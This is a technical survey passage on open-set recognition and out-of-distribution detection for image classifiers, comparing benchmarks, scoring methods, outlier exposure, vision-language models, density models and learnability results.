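The choice of stand-in classes can matter more than the choice of score. Cruz and colleagues set the thresholds with easy unknown classes and tested on hard ones. On the Hiera-H network, PostMax had a higher AUROC than plain confidence (77% against 73%) but lower operational accuracy (63.4% against 67.3%), because the threshold that suited the easy classes fit the hard ones poorly.

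## Which open-set methods do best, and do large pretrained models change the result?

Making a classifier more accurate on its known classes has often improved open-set recognition more than switching to a specialised method. The best recent scoring methods beat the classifier's plain confidence on large tests, mostly by a few points, but the ranking depends on the network and the unknown classes. Large pretrained models do even better, although some were trained on classes that the test treats as unknown.

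### Accuracy on the known classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at detecting images from new ones. They trained a small network on the usual benchmarks of digits, house numbers and small photographs, using ordinary training and two versions of the reciprocal-point method. The correlation between closed-set accuracy and the AUROC for separating known from unknown images was 0.95.

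That figure probably overstates how much accuracy affects detection, because it pools datasets of different difficulty. Classifying known classes and rejecting unknown ones are both easy for handwritten digits and both hard for TinyImageNet. Pooling them would therefore produce some correlation even if accuracy had no influence on detection.

Tests on a single dataset are better evidence. Vaze and colleagues also compared networks of many designs that recognise the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in size, it was at least 0.99 for both.

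The relationship between accuracy and AUROC doesn't hold between tasks. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) trained one network to tell dog breeds apart and another on a mixture of ImageNet classes. The dog network was less accurate (68% against 78%), but its AUROC was higher (97% against 84%, using the largest logit as the score). The dog network had to reject things like vehicles and food, while the other network had to reject classes similar to its known ones.

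Vaze and colleagues suggest a theoretical reason for the correlation. A network that reached the lowest possible training loss on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. A more accurate network should be closer to that ideal, so its low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class. This last step is weak, because calibration only concerns inputs that belong to one of the known classes. Another possible explanation is that better training gives a network more detailed features, which reduces the overlap between known and unknown images.

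### How a well-trained baseline compares

If accuracy helps, the simplest open-set method is to train an ordinary classifier well. Vaze and colleagues trained the small network for longer, altered the training images more strongly and softened the training labels slightly. They also tried scoring images by the largest logit instead of confidence. The table shows AUROC with the original training, as published, and with the improved training.

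| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Mean of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 67.7 → 90.1 | 57.7 → 82.7 | 79.0 → 92.8 |
| Counterfactual images | 69.9 → 87.2 | 58.6 → 62.6 | 80.8 → 86.6 |
| Reciprocal points with generated images | 91.0 → 93.9 | 78.2 → 82.5 | 93.0 → 94.5 |
| Maximum logit (improved training only) | 93.6 | 83.0 | 94.6 |

Most of the baseline's improvement came from better training, which raised the mean AUROC of plain confidence by almost 14 points. Switching to the maximum logit added less than 2 points. With the same improvements, reciprocal points and the maximum logit performed almost equally well. The counterfactual-image method had been ahead of plain confidence but ended up 6 points behind it.

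Earlier papers had therefore compared new methods with a poorly trained baseline. Many also left out closed-set accuracy, so readers could not tell how much of an improvement came from better classification. But Vaze and colleagues' comparison put OpenHybrid, a density-based method, at a disadvantage. They could not match its published results, probably because its developers had trained it for over ten times as many epochs.

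### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

The small benchmarks also leave it unclear what a network is detecting. In one, a network trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries has to reject images of classes such as bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. It might do so by reacting to textures or backgrounds instead of recognising that the object is new.

Vaze and colleagues therefore proposed the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Three of its four parts each cover a single category: bird species, car models or aircraft models. A classifier that has learned to tell 100 bird species apart has had a reasonable chance to learn what distinguishes one species from another, so it is fair to test whether it notices a new one.

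The benchmark sorts unknown classes by how similar they are to known ones. Its bird test uses the split of 200 species that Sun and Dong describe. The split is based on how often each of 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, appears in photographs of a species.

For ImageNet, the benchmark uses WordNet, a tree of concepts in which "elephant" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". Vaze and colleagues added up the steps from each candidate class to all 1,000 known classes, then chose 1,000 classes with low totals as hard and 1,000 with high totals as easy. This measure is cruder, because a class can be very close to one known class and still have a high total.

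The table compares the AUROC of the two leading approaches, with easy classes before the slash and hard ones after it.

| Method | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal points | 83.5 / 75.5 | 87.0 / 77.7 | 79.3 / 74.0 |
| Maximum logit | 88.3 / 79.3 | 90.7 / 82.3 | 78.7 / 72.8 |

The ordinary classifier was clearly better on birds and aircraft and slightly worse on ImageNet. The hard classes lowered the ImageNet results by 5 to 6 points, but raising the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered them by only about 0.6 points. Openness, which depends only on the number of classes, is therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

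### Testing OOD and open-set methods on each other's benchmarks

Researchers developed OOD detectors and open-set methods largely separately, so few had tested them on the same tasks. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested both on the same tasks in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, using a ResNet-18. For the OOD tests, they trained it on CIFAR-10 and used six other datasets as the unfamiliar images. For the open-set tests, they used four of the usual splits into known and unknown classes. The table gives mean AUROC.

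| Training | Score | OOD tests | Open-set tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Confidence | 93.4 | 88.9 |
| Ordinary | Maximum logit | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| Ordinary | G-ODIN | 97.2 | 86.2 |
| Reciprocal points | Maximum logit | 95.0 | 92.3 |
| Outlier exposure | Maximum logit | 98.6 | 93.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that methods that do well on either the OOD tests or the open-set tests tend to do well on both. One exception is G-ODIN, which slightly alters each image and rescales the logits before scoring the image. It was the best score for an ordinary network on the OOD tests but did worse than plain confidence on the open-set tests.

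Outlier exposure had the highest average on both kinds of test. But on TinyImageNet, the hardest open-set task, it scored 80.2% with the maximum logit, slightly below the 81.3% for ordinary training.

### Why outlier exposure fell behind on larger tests

Wang and colleagues then used larger networks and the Semantic Shift Benchmark. For outlier exposure, they tried outliers from Places, a collection of scene photographs, and from YFCC15M, a large general photograph collection. The table shows AUROC with the maximum logit on easy and hard unknown classes.

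| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 94.0 / 82.2 | 90.7 / 82.6 |
| Reciprocal points | 79.9 / 74.6 | 83.5 / 75.5 | 94.8 / 83.6 | 87.0 / 77.7 |
| Outlier exposure, Places | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 88.4 / 79.2 |
| Outlier exposure, YFCC15M | 79.4 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 70.3 | 84.0 / 71.3 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

Outlier exposure still helped a little on ImageNet when the outliers came from Places. On birds, cars and aircraft, it did worse than ordinary training with either outlier source, in one case by over 16 points.

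Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the outliers no longer resembled the test images. In the small tests, the nearest neighbours of unfamiliar test images were mostly among the 300,000 outliers used in training, but in the large tests they often were not. They also measured the distance between outliers and test images in two ways, and detection got worse as either distance grew.

In the most convincing check, Wang and colleagues repeated the small tests and changed only the outliers. Outlier exposure did worse with YFCC15M than with the original 300,000 images. The size of the outlier collection therefore mattered less than its similarity to the images the classifier would later process, which users usually can't know in advance.

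### When do scores sensitive to feature length help?

Wang and colleagues found that the maximum logit and the energy score did best overall across their tests, and attribute this to unfamiliar images having shorter feature vectors. Both scores depend on the length of the feature vector, which affects confidence much less once one class clearly leads.

The advantage depends on how the network was trained. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. With mixup, the energy score's average on the small OOD tests fell from 94.5% to 83.5%, below the 87.8% of plain confidence. Wang and colleagues think this is because splitting the label between two classes discourages large logits.

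The large tests support a narrower conclusion than the overall one. With ordinary training, the maximum logit and confidence scored within 0.2 points of each other on unknown ImageNet classes and unknown birds. The maximum logit was clearly better only under covariate shift, where it scored 86.7% against 80.5% for confidence in detecting drawings and other artistic versions of known ImageNet classes.

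Rejecting a recognisable drawing of a dog is not a success in open-set recognition. Wang and colleagues partly address this with outlier-aware accuracy, which counts an accepted image as a success if the classifier labels it correctly, and a rejected image as a success if the classifier would have mislabelled it. Averaged over thresholds, outlier-aware accuracy was 0.661 for confidence and 0.658 for the maximum logit, so the advantage disappeared.

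The maximum logit often does worse than confidence on the largest networks. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared the two on five ImageNet networks and four sets of unfamiliar images, and confidence had the larger area under the OSCR curve in all 20 cases. This fits Cruz and colleagues' finding that, in such networks, unknown images can have longer feature vectors than known ones.

Which score does better also depends on the measure. In *GHOST*, confidence had a higher AUROC than the maximum logit in all eight comparisons, but the maximum logit had a lower FPR95 in all eight. Neither score is a safe default for every network and purpose.

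### Fifteen combinations on ImageNet

Bisgin and colleagues combined three ways of training a ResNet-50 with five ways of scoring its outputs. They trained the network normally, with an extra class for background images, or with the Entropic Open-Set loss, which trains it to give uniform probabilities on background images. The scores included confidence, the maximum logit and OpenMax.

They designed three tasks that differ in difficulty. In the task where unknown images are easiest to reject, the known classes are dog breeds, the background images show other four-legged animals, and the unknown images show unrelated things. In the hardest task, all three groups contain similar classes. The table shows the share of known images that the system accepted and labelled correctly when it accepted 1% or 10% of the unknown images.

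| Training and score | Distant unknowns, 1% | Distant unknowns, 10% | Similar unknowns, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 31.9% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Ordinary, maximum logit | 50.3% | 65.6% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary, OpenMax | 55.4% | 61.6% | 54.6% |
| Entropic Open-Set, confidence | 40.8% | 66.7% | 56.8% |
| Entropic Open-Set, OpenMax | 58.6% | 67.2% | 57.4% |

The choice of method mattered a lot when the unknown classes were distant from the known ones, especially at the strict 1% limit. Combining a special loss with OpenMax worked better than using either alone. When the unknown classes were similar to the known ones, all the methods in the table were within 6 points of each other, and Bisgin and colleagues conclude that none gave a reasonable improvement over a confidence threshold.

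AUROC would have led to a different conclusion. On the task with similar classes, the maximum logit raised the ordinary network's AUROC from 80.1% to 83.6% but lowered the share of correct answers at the 10% limit from 54.0% to 51.9%. Because AUROC can mislead in this way, Bisgin and colleagues strongly advise against using it to compare open-set methods.

Their results also show that background training helps much more when the images to reject come from the background classes used in training. On the task with similar classes, the Entropic Open-Set loss with a confidence threshold raised the share of correct answers from 43.3% to 65.6% when the images to reject were new images from those classes. The gain was only 3 points when they came from classes the network had not seen in training.

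### How GHOST and COSTARR compare

GHOST and COSTARR compare an input's features with those typical of the predicted class. Both papers report results for two large ImageNet networks, MAE-H and ConvNeXtV2-H, on two sets of unfamiliar photographs, but neither compares the two methods directly. The table gives the area under the OSCR curve, in percent.

| Paper | Score | MAE-H, NINCO | MAE-H, OpenImage-O | ConvNeXtV2-H, NINCO | ConvNeXtV2-H, OpenImage-O |
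|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GHOST* | Confidence | 78 | 76 | 75 | 79 |
| *GHOST* | GHOST | 81 | 84 | 79 | 83 |
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | Confidence | 75.5 | 78.5 | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | PostMax | 77.2 | 83.9 | 77.3 | 82.7 |
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | COSTARR | 80.3 | 84.8 | 78.2 | 83.1 |

GHOST and COSTARR both beat plain confidence by 3 to 8 points and are within about a point of each other. That gap is too small to rank them, because the two papers' figures for plain confidence differ by up to 2.5 points on what should be nearly the same test. Several of the same researchers developed PostMax, GHOST and COSTARR, so tests by other groups would be useful.

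These gains are useful, but they leave many errors. At the threshold that kept 95% of its closed-set accuracy, MAE-H wrongly accepted 35% of the NINCO photographs with GHOST and 51% with confidence. On the hard ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, it wrongly accepted 53% with GHOST and 64% with confidence.

GHOST's advantage also varies by dataset and network. It had almost no advantage on photographs from Places, where its AUROC with ConvNeXtV2-H was 82.7%, compared with 83.2% for confidence. It did poorly on DenseNet-121, an older and less accurate network.

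OpenOOD, a shared set of benchmarks with a public leaderboard, was meant to make such comparisons more consistent. When *GHOST* appeared in 2025, the nearest-neighbour method NNGuide led OpenOOD's ImageNet leaderboard. But with MAE-H, NNGuide had an AUROC of only 55% on NINCO, against 83% for confidence and 91% for GHOST, so a high place on the leaderboard does not guarantee good results on another network. On OpenOOD itself, with a transformer called Swin-T, GHOST had an AUROC of 85.0% for near inputs and 91.1% for far ones. It beat the other scores for trained networks on near inputs, but the paper does not claim the same for far ones.

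### Mislabelled unknowns

Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmarks. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite an audit that found over 40% overlap between the known ImageNet classes and the supposedly unknown images in the Semantic Shift Benchmark's ImageNet splits. It also found an overlap of 59.5% for Places and 20% for Textures, another common source of unfamiliar images.

Wrong labels can lower scores a lot. Suppose 40% of the "unknown" images really show known classes. A perfect detector would score these like any other known image, so it would rank them correctly only half the time. Its AUROC would be $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5$, or 80%. Published results on the ImageNet splits mostly lie between 70% and 84%, so wrong labels could account for a good part of the shortfall from 100%.

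NINCO avoids this overlap by design, so its results are more trustworthy. The Semantic Shift Benchmark's bird, car and aircraft classes also avoid the overlap, because the known and unknown classes come from the same labelled dataset.

### Why CLIP still has a closed list

CLIP and similar vision-language models let a user type in any class name, but they still have the problem of unknown classes because they choose only among the names they are given. The model turns the photograph and each name into vectors, then picks the name whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's. Softmax can turn the similarities into probabilities, but these add up to one over the listed names, which leaves no probability for an unlisted class.

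For example, suppose a photograph of a wolf has a similarity of 0.26 to "dog", 0.20 to "cat" and 0.18 to "horse", and the model multiplies these by 100 before applying softmax. It then gives "dog" a probability of 99.7%. If the user adds "wolf", with a similarity of 0.30, the probability of "dog" falls to 1.8%. The model's representation of the photograph was already closer to "wolf" than to the other names, but the model could not choose "wolf" until it was on the list.

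*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) measured how well these models reject an image when its correct name is missing from the list of classes. Six models, including CLIP, classified each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the correct name removed. In the second run, every available answer was wrong, so the model should have rejected the image.

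With the full list, the models were 62% to 79% accurate. Miller and colleagues' figures imply that a threshold on the models' usual probability, set to keep 95% of these correct answers, also let through 62% to 71% of the images whose name was missing. The lowest rate with any score was about 53%. The test is demanding because removing one dog breed leaves many similar breeds on the list.

Raw cosine similarity was a worse score than softmax probability, with an AUROC of 72.2% versus 79.7% for CLIP. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, which is information that sometimes helps the maximum logit in ordinary classifiers. Softmax at least compares the best-matching class name with the others.

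Extending the list of class names to cover every noun is not a practical solution. When Miller and colleagues added names that were related to ImageNet's but not too close, both accuracy and rejection got worse, because each new name is another possible wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues also tried adding meaningless words such as "braxl" to the list of names and rejecting any image that matched one of them best. With 2,500 such words, a model called ImageBind accepted 22,872 of the 50,000 images whose names were missing from the list, but its accuracy on the full list fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. With CLIP, the method removed about 30% of the errors but hardly improved precision across thresholds. For some models, the words mostly caught errors that already had low confidence.

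More accurate vision-language classifiers also tended to be better at rejection, as Vaze and colleagues had found for ordinary classifiers. The pattern did not hold among the seven models that locate objects in a scene, where the most accurate was the worst at rejection.

The six classifiers are old, and newer models may well make fewer errors. But any model that has to choose from a list still needs a rule for rejecting every option.

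### Had the models already seen the unknown classes?

Pretraining can make an open-set test easier than it looks. Among the networks Vaze and colleagues compared on ImageNet, a vision transformer did not follow the general relation between accuracy and detection. Its developers had pretrained it on the larger ImageNet-21K, which includes the classes the test treated as unknown. Fine-tuning removed those classes from its possible answers, but the network could still use the features it had learned from them.

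ImageNet contains some of the classes in the bird, car and aircraft tests that Vaze and colleagues used, so they started from a network trained on unlabelled photographs of places instead. Similar overlap is a concern for the 99.0% AUROC that Pearce and colleagues reported for a network pretrained on ImageNet, because their datasets included pets and ImageNet contains many dog breeds.

Large networks can improve open-set recognition even when trained only on images of the known classes, as the versions of MAE-H, ConvNeXtV2-H and Hiera-H in these comparisons were, using the 1,000 known ImageNet classes. In Rabinowitz and colleagues' tests on NINCO, switching from ResNet-50 to Hiera-H raised the OSCR area of plain confidence from 66.4% to 76.0%. Keeping ResNet-50 but replacing plain confidence with COSTARR raised it only to 69.9%. Part of the gain from Hiera-H reflects better classification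 of known images, which also counts towards the OSCR area.

Miller and colleagues found that CLIP-style models did not reliably reject objects from "unknown" classes, even though the models had probably learned most of those classes in pretraining. The results do not show how the same models would treat an object absent from their training data, such as a product launched later.

### Guessing by language models

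Language models can decline to answer a question, but they often guess instead. The AA-Omniscience test, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), has 6,000 factual questions and penalises wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model does not answer correctly, including those it declines. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. These figures do not measure open-set recognition, because each question has a correct answer that the model could have given, whereas an image from an unknown class has no correct answer on the classifier's list. The rate also leaves out correct answers, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

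## Can a classifier trained only on known classes detect unknown ones at all?

A classifier trained only on known classes can often detect unknown ones, but nothing in its training ensures that it will. Li and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the whole approach that a better score, a larger model or a Bayesian posterior cannot fix. Training a network to separate cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes either animal from a wolf or an aeroplane.

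The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{known}}(x)},$$

which compares how likely the input is under the two distributions. Paplhám and colleagues point out that this holds however one weighs false alarms against misses, since the weighting only moves the threshold. A classifier's confidence instead measures how sure the network is about which known label to give. Distance in feature space measures how unusual the input looks to a network trained for another task. Either may track the ratio on a particular benchmark, but neither has to.

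### When the features overlap

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and lorries. It classified 95% of test images from those classes correctly. They then tried to detect dogs by Mahalanobis distance, a common feature-based score. If $h$ is the feature vector, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the training features, the score is

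$$\min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Training on the three known classes had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

Li and colleagues tested how common such overlap is by training a linear classifier to separate the features of known and unfamiliar images, then evaluating it on held-out features. They call the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score irreducible error, because they argue that no feature-based score could do better. This claim is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary can sometimes separate features that a flat one cannot. The test is still informative because the linear classifier is trained on examples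 of the unfamiliar images, which a real detector lacks.

With ImageNet as the known data, they tested networks of increasing size on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. The largest was a version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabeled images. Its irreducible error was still over 5%, but the linear classifier's AUROC was therefore not far below 95%, so the features contained most of the information needed for detection.

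### Not knowing which features matter

Existing scores perform much worse than the linear classifier, mainly because they are computed without information about which features to use. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unknown class differs from the nearest known class by 4 in just one of them. Mahalanobis distance on that feature alone would have an AUROC of 99.5%. With all 512, random variation in the other features obscures the difference, and the AUROC falls to about 64%.

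Li and colleagues measured this loss on four ImageNet networks by pooling the features of known and unfamiliar inputs and keeping only the main directions of variation. With the number of directions that gave the best result, detection by Mahalanobis distance improved by over 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Choosing the right features therefore requires knowing something about the inputs the detector will have to reject.

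### When confidence measures the wrong thing

Confidence has two further weaknesses. A known image may deserve low confidence because several labels fit it. Many ImageNet photographs show more than one object, and the logit-based scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. An unfamiliar image can also get high confidence. A small network trained on cars and lorries classified dogs as lorries with nearly the same confidence as it gave real lorries. On images of stripes from Textures, every logit-based score was close to chance for the ImageNet networks tested.

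Across 14 ImageNet models and three sets of unfamiliar images, plain confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The maximum logit, energy score and entropy also averaged over 60%. A score with no information would have an FPR95 of 95%. Results varied widely between models. With the maximum logit on ImageNet-OOD, FPR95 was 84.6% for ResNet-18 and 44.8% for the largest DINOv2 model.

The same study tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. FPR95 was 95% to 96% on sentence pairs from image captions and 83% to 88% on questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia. The caption result is weak evidence about unknown classes because the caption pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so accepting them may well be correct.

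### What the usual remedies change

Two methods that combine features with logits, ViM and a simple sum of confidence and Mahalanobis distance, helped some models on Textures but had no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

Li and colleagues object that the epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian methods shrinks as data from the known classes accumulate, even though unknown classes remain just as unknown. In the earlier probit example, a logit gap of 4 with a variance of 16 gave a confidence of 81%. If the variance falls in proportion to the size of the training set, ten times as much data raises the confidence to 96%, and a hundred times as much raises it to 98%, the same as without a posterior.

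They observed this contraction with a last-layer Laplace approximation fitted to a ResNet-18's features for aeroplanes, dogs and lorries. As the training set grew, detection worsened towards the plain network's level.

The objection holds for this model but not for every Bayesian model, because it depends on the known data eventually determining all the weights that matter. If every training digit has black corners, adding more such digits never determines the weights on the corner pixels. Similarly, a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel stays uncertain far from its data however many examples it has. In such cases the prior determines how much uncertainty remains, so a suitable prior can preserve it.

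Researchers disagree about whether detection is still a valid test of epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) accepts the critique and rejects detection as a measure of the epistemic uncertainty it studies. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) cites the critique but still uses the test. It found that the entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty worked best of the three measures tested on CIFAR-10, but it warns that AUROC also depends on the kind of shift. *probly* (2026) still calls detection a standard test because an input from an unseen distribution is the clearest case of ignorance.

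Outlier exposure gives a network information about unfamiliar inputs, but it can also make the network too cautious. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most unfamiliar datasets, though not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. However, its accuracy under covariate shift was over 10 points lower, because training it to be unsure about a wide range of photographs had also affected its predictions on recognisable images of the known classes.

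Adding an extra class for unknown inputs has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It rejected bottles and cans well but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. This was a severe test because the network had only two outlier classes to learn from. Rashid and colleagues trained their extra class on 300,000 varied images, and it did much better. An extra class can therefore work well if its training examples are broad enough to cover the unknown inputs that occur in practice.

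### Why density models do not escape

A density model estimates how common an input is among the known data and needs no class labels. This seems more direct than using a classifier, but it supplies only the denominator of the ideal ratio. Rejecting low-density inputs amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the input space.

In Li and colleagues' illustration of the problem, known inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The density model is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The table gives its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of known inputs, where 0 is a perfect fit, and the AUROC when its density is used as the score.

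| Model mean $\mu$ | Divergence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.0 | 92.1% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 91.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 85.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50.0% |

The perfect model is not the best detector, because moving its mean to the left improves detection. The ideal ratio here is $e^{2x-2}$, which increases with $x$, so the model should treat inputs far to the left as familiar, however rare they are. The models with means of −1 and 1 fit the known data equally badly, but the first detects well and the second does no better than chance. If the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, their results would be reversed.

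Density also depends on the coordinates used to record the input, an effect Le Lan and Dinh (2020) examined in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For example, let $x$ lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. The value 0.9 then has nine times the density of 0.1. If one records $x^2$ instead, the density is 1 everywhere and the difference disappears. The ideal ratio stays the same because the change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor.

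*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that several types of density model trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than their own training images. An input can have high density without being typical. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, for example, the origin has the highest density, but samples almost always lie about 55 units away from it.

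One could instead test for typicality by checking whether an input's distance from the origin is close to 55. Li and colleagues reply that this choice of test is also arbitrary. The origin itself fails it, but would pass a test based on the average of an input's coordinates, which is close to zero for typical samples too.

Their experiments show that the conflict between fit and detection also arises with real images. They fitted a Gaussian to the ResNet-50 features of each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did this, the fit to known images got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A diffusion transformer, a more recent kind of image generator, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct texture images accurately even though it had never trained on them.

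### What learning theory allows

Learning theory shows the same limits in a more general form, for any algorithm that learns from known data alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls detection learnable for a family of pairs of known and unfamiliar distributions if one algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible error for every pair in the family as the training set grows. Detection is not learnable in this sense for all distributions at once, although ordinary classification can meet a similar standard.

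When known and unfamiliar inputs overlap, an algorithm trained only on known classes can't always make the best decision about which inputs to reject. Suppose 20% of known inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones fall in a region where they can't be told apart, and all other inputs are easy. If 10% of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting those in the region causes an error rate of 5% and rejecting them causes 18%. If half are unfamiliar, accepting causes 25% and rejecting 10%. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from them which decision is better.

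*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves impossibility results for AUROC too, even though AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Different unfamiliar distributions can overlap with different parts of the known data and so require different rankings.

Removing the overlap does not guarantee success either. Fang and colleagues proved that, for fully connected ReLU networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because a CIFAR-10 image can take $256^{3072}$ different values. A detector that accepted only images it had already seen would reject practically every new picture of a dog.

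They prove that detection is learnable only under stronger assumptions. If the inputs are bounded and only finitely many known distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds: for each known distribution, a single rule must be close to optimal on the known inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. Under suitable conditions, detection is also learnable when a gap separates known from unfamiliar inputs, as with far inputs. The theory gives no general guarantee for near inputs, which may overlap with the known ones.

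Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more optimistic conclusions because they relax the standard from uniform to non-uniform learning. Uniform learning requires one training-set size large enough for every distribution in the family, while non-uniform learning lets the required size depend on the distribution. The table summarises their results.

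| Assumption | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size | Yes | If the known region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and one distribution has a smooth density | Yes | If the known region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex | No | No |
| The same, and the known distribution has a density | Yes | No |

If a gap of size $\tau$ separates unfamiliar inputs from known ones, a classifier can accept every input within $\tau$ of a training example. None of these inputs can be unfamiliar, and the accepted region covers more of the known distribution as examples accumulate. The smoothness result is more surprising because it requires no fixed gap, so unfamiliar inputs can lie near known ones. If a density cannot change abruptly, little of its probability can lie close to the border between the known and unfamiliar regions.

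Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that error-free detection can be learned whenever it is possible, as long as the rules are simple enough. Suppose all unfamiliar inputs lie at a single point between 0 and 1, and known inputs can be anywhere else in that interval. A rule that excludes one point is very simple, but a learner can't tell from any finite set of known examples which point to exclude.

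These results show that detection is possible in principle, but they are hard to apply in practice. The user must know the size of the gap or the degree of smoothness in advance. Covering a region with small balls also takes a huge number of examples when there are many dimensions. In 20 dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of balls by about a million. The separation must also exist in the space the detector uses. Photographs of cats and dogs differ as images, but their features overlapped in the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and lorries.

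### Useful detection without a guarantee

A detector can be useful without solving the general problem, and this is the best reply to Li and colleagues. A hospital or factory may face a narrow range of unfamiliar inputs, and rejecting half of them is better than rejecting none. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* proposes judging a safety monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions rather than by whether it identifies unfamiliar inputs. This standard is close to Wang and colleagues' outlier-aware accuracy, and it suits open-set recognition fairly well, because any label the classifier gives to an input from an unknown class is wrong.

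Balachandran (2026) responds to the critique in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, arguing that some apparent detection failures are caused by faulty benchmarks. A detector for unfamiliar documents initially had an AUROC of 32.6% on memos, far below chance. But the classifier had been trained on memos, and the detector's examples of familiar documents also included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

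The corrected tests also compared plain Mahalanobis distance with a linear classifier that had access to labelled unfamiliar documents. The table gives AUROC for four document types, each left out of training in turn.

| Type left out | Mahalanobis distance | Linear classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Memo | 93.7% | 98.5% |
| Résumé | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| Form | 91.4% | 96.7% |
| Scientific | 86.2% | 95.9% |

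Every row shows the gap that Li and colleagues describe, yet the ordinary detector does well. The gap is only approximate because the two columns use different measurements from the same network. Results were much worse for a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where no detector without labels exceeded 60%, while the linear classifier reached 88.2%. The models were fine-tuned from pretrained ones, which may have already seen similar text or documents.

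The other main reply is that richer features can help, and Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining does. Two studies suggest that ordinary training discards useful information. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that forcing the features of each class into a tight cluster made detection worse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) trained classifiers to predict labels and also retain information from DINOv2's features. For ResNet-50, this lowered the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 25.6% to 13.9% on images outside the training data's subject area.

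DINOv2's own features did even better on those images, with an FPR95 of 1.1%, but their FPR95 was 81.2% on unknown classes from the same subject area. Rich general features make it easy to notice a different kind of image, but they don't indicate which differences between similar classes matter. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes detecting these similar unknown classes as largely unsolved.

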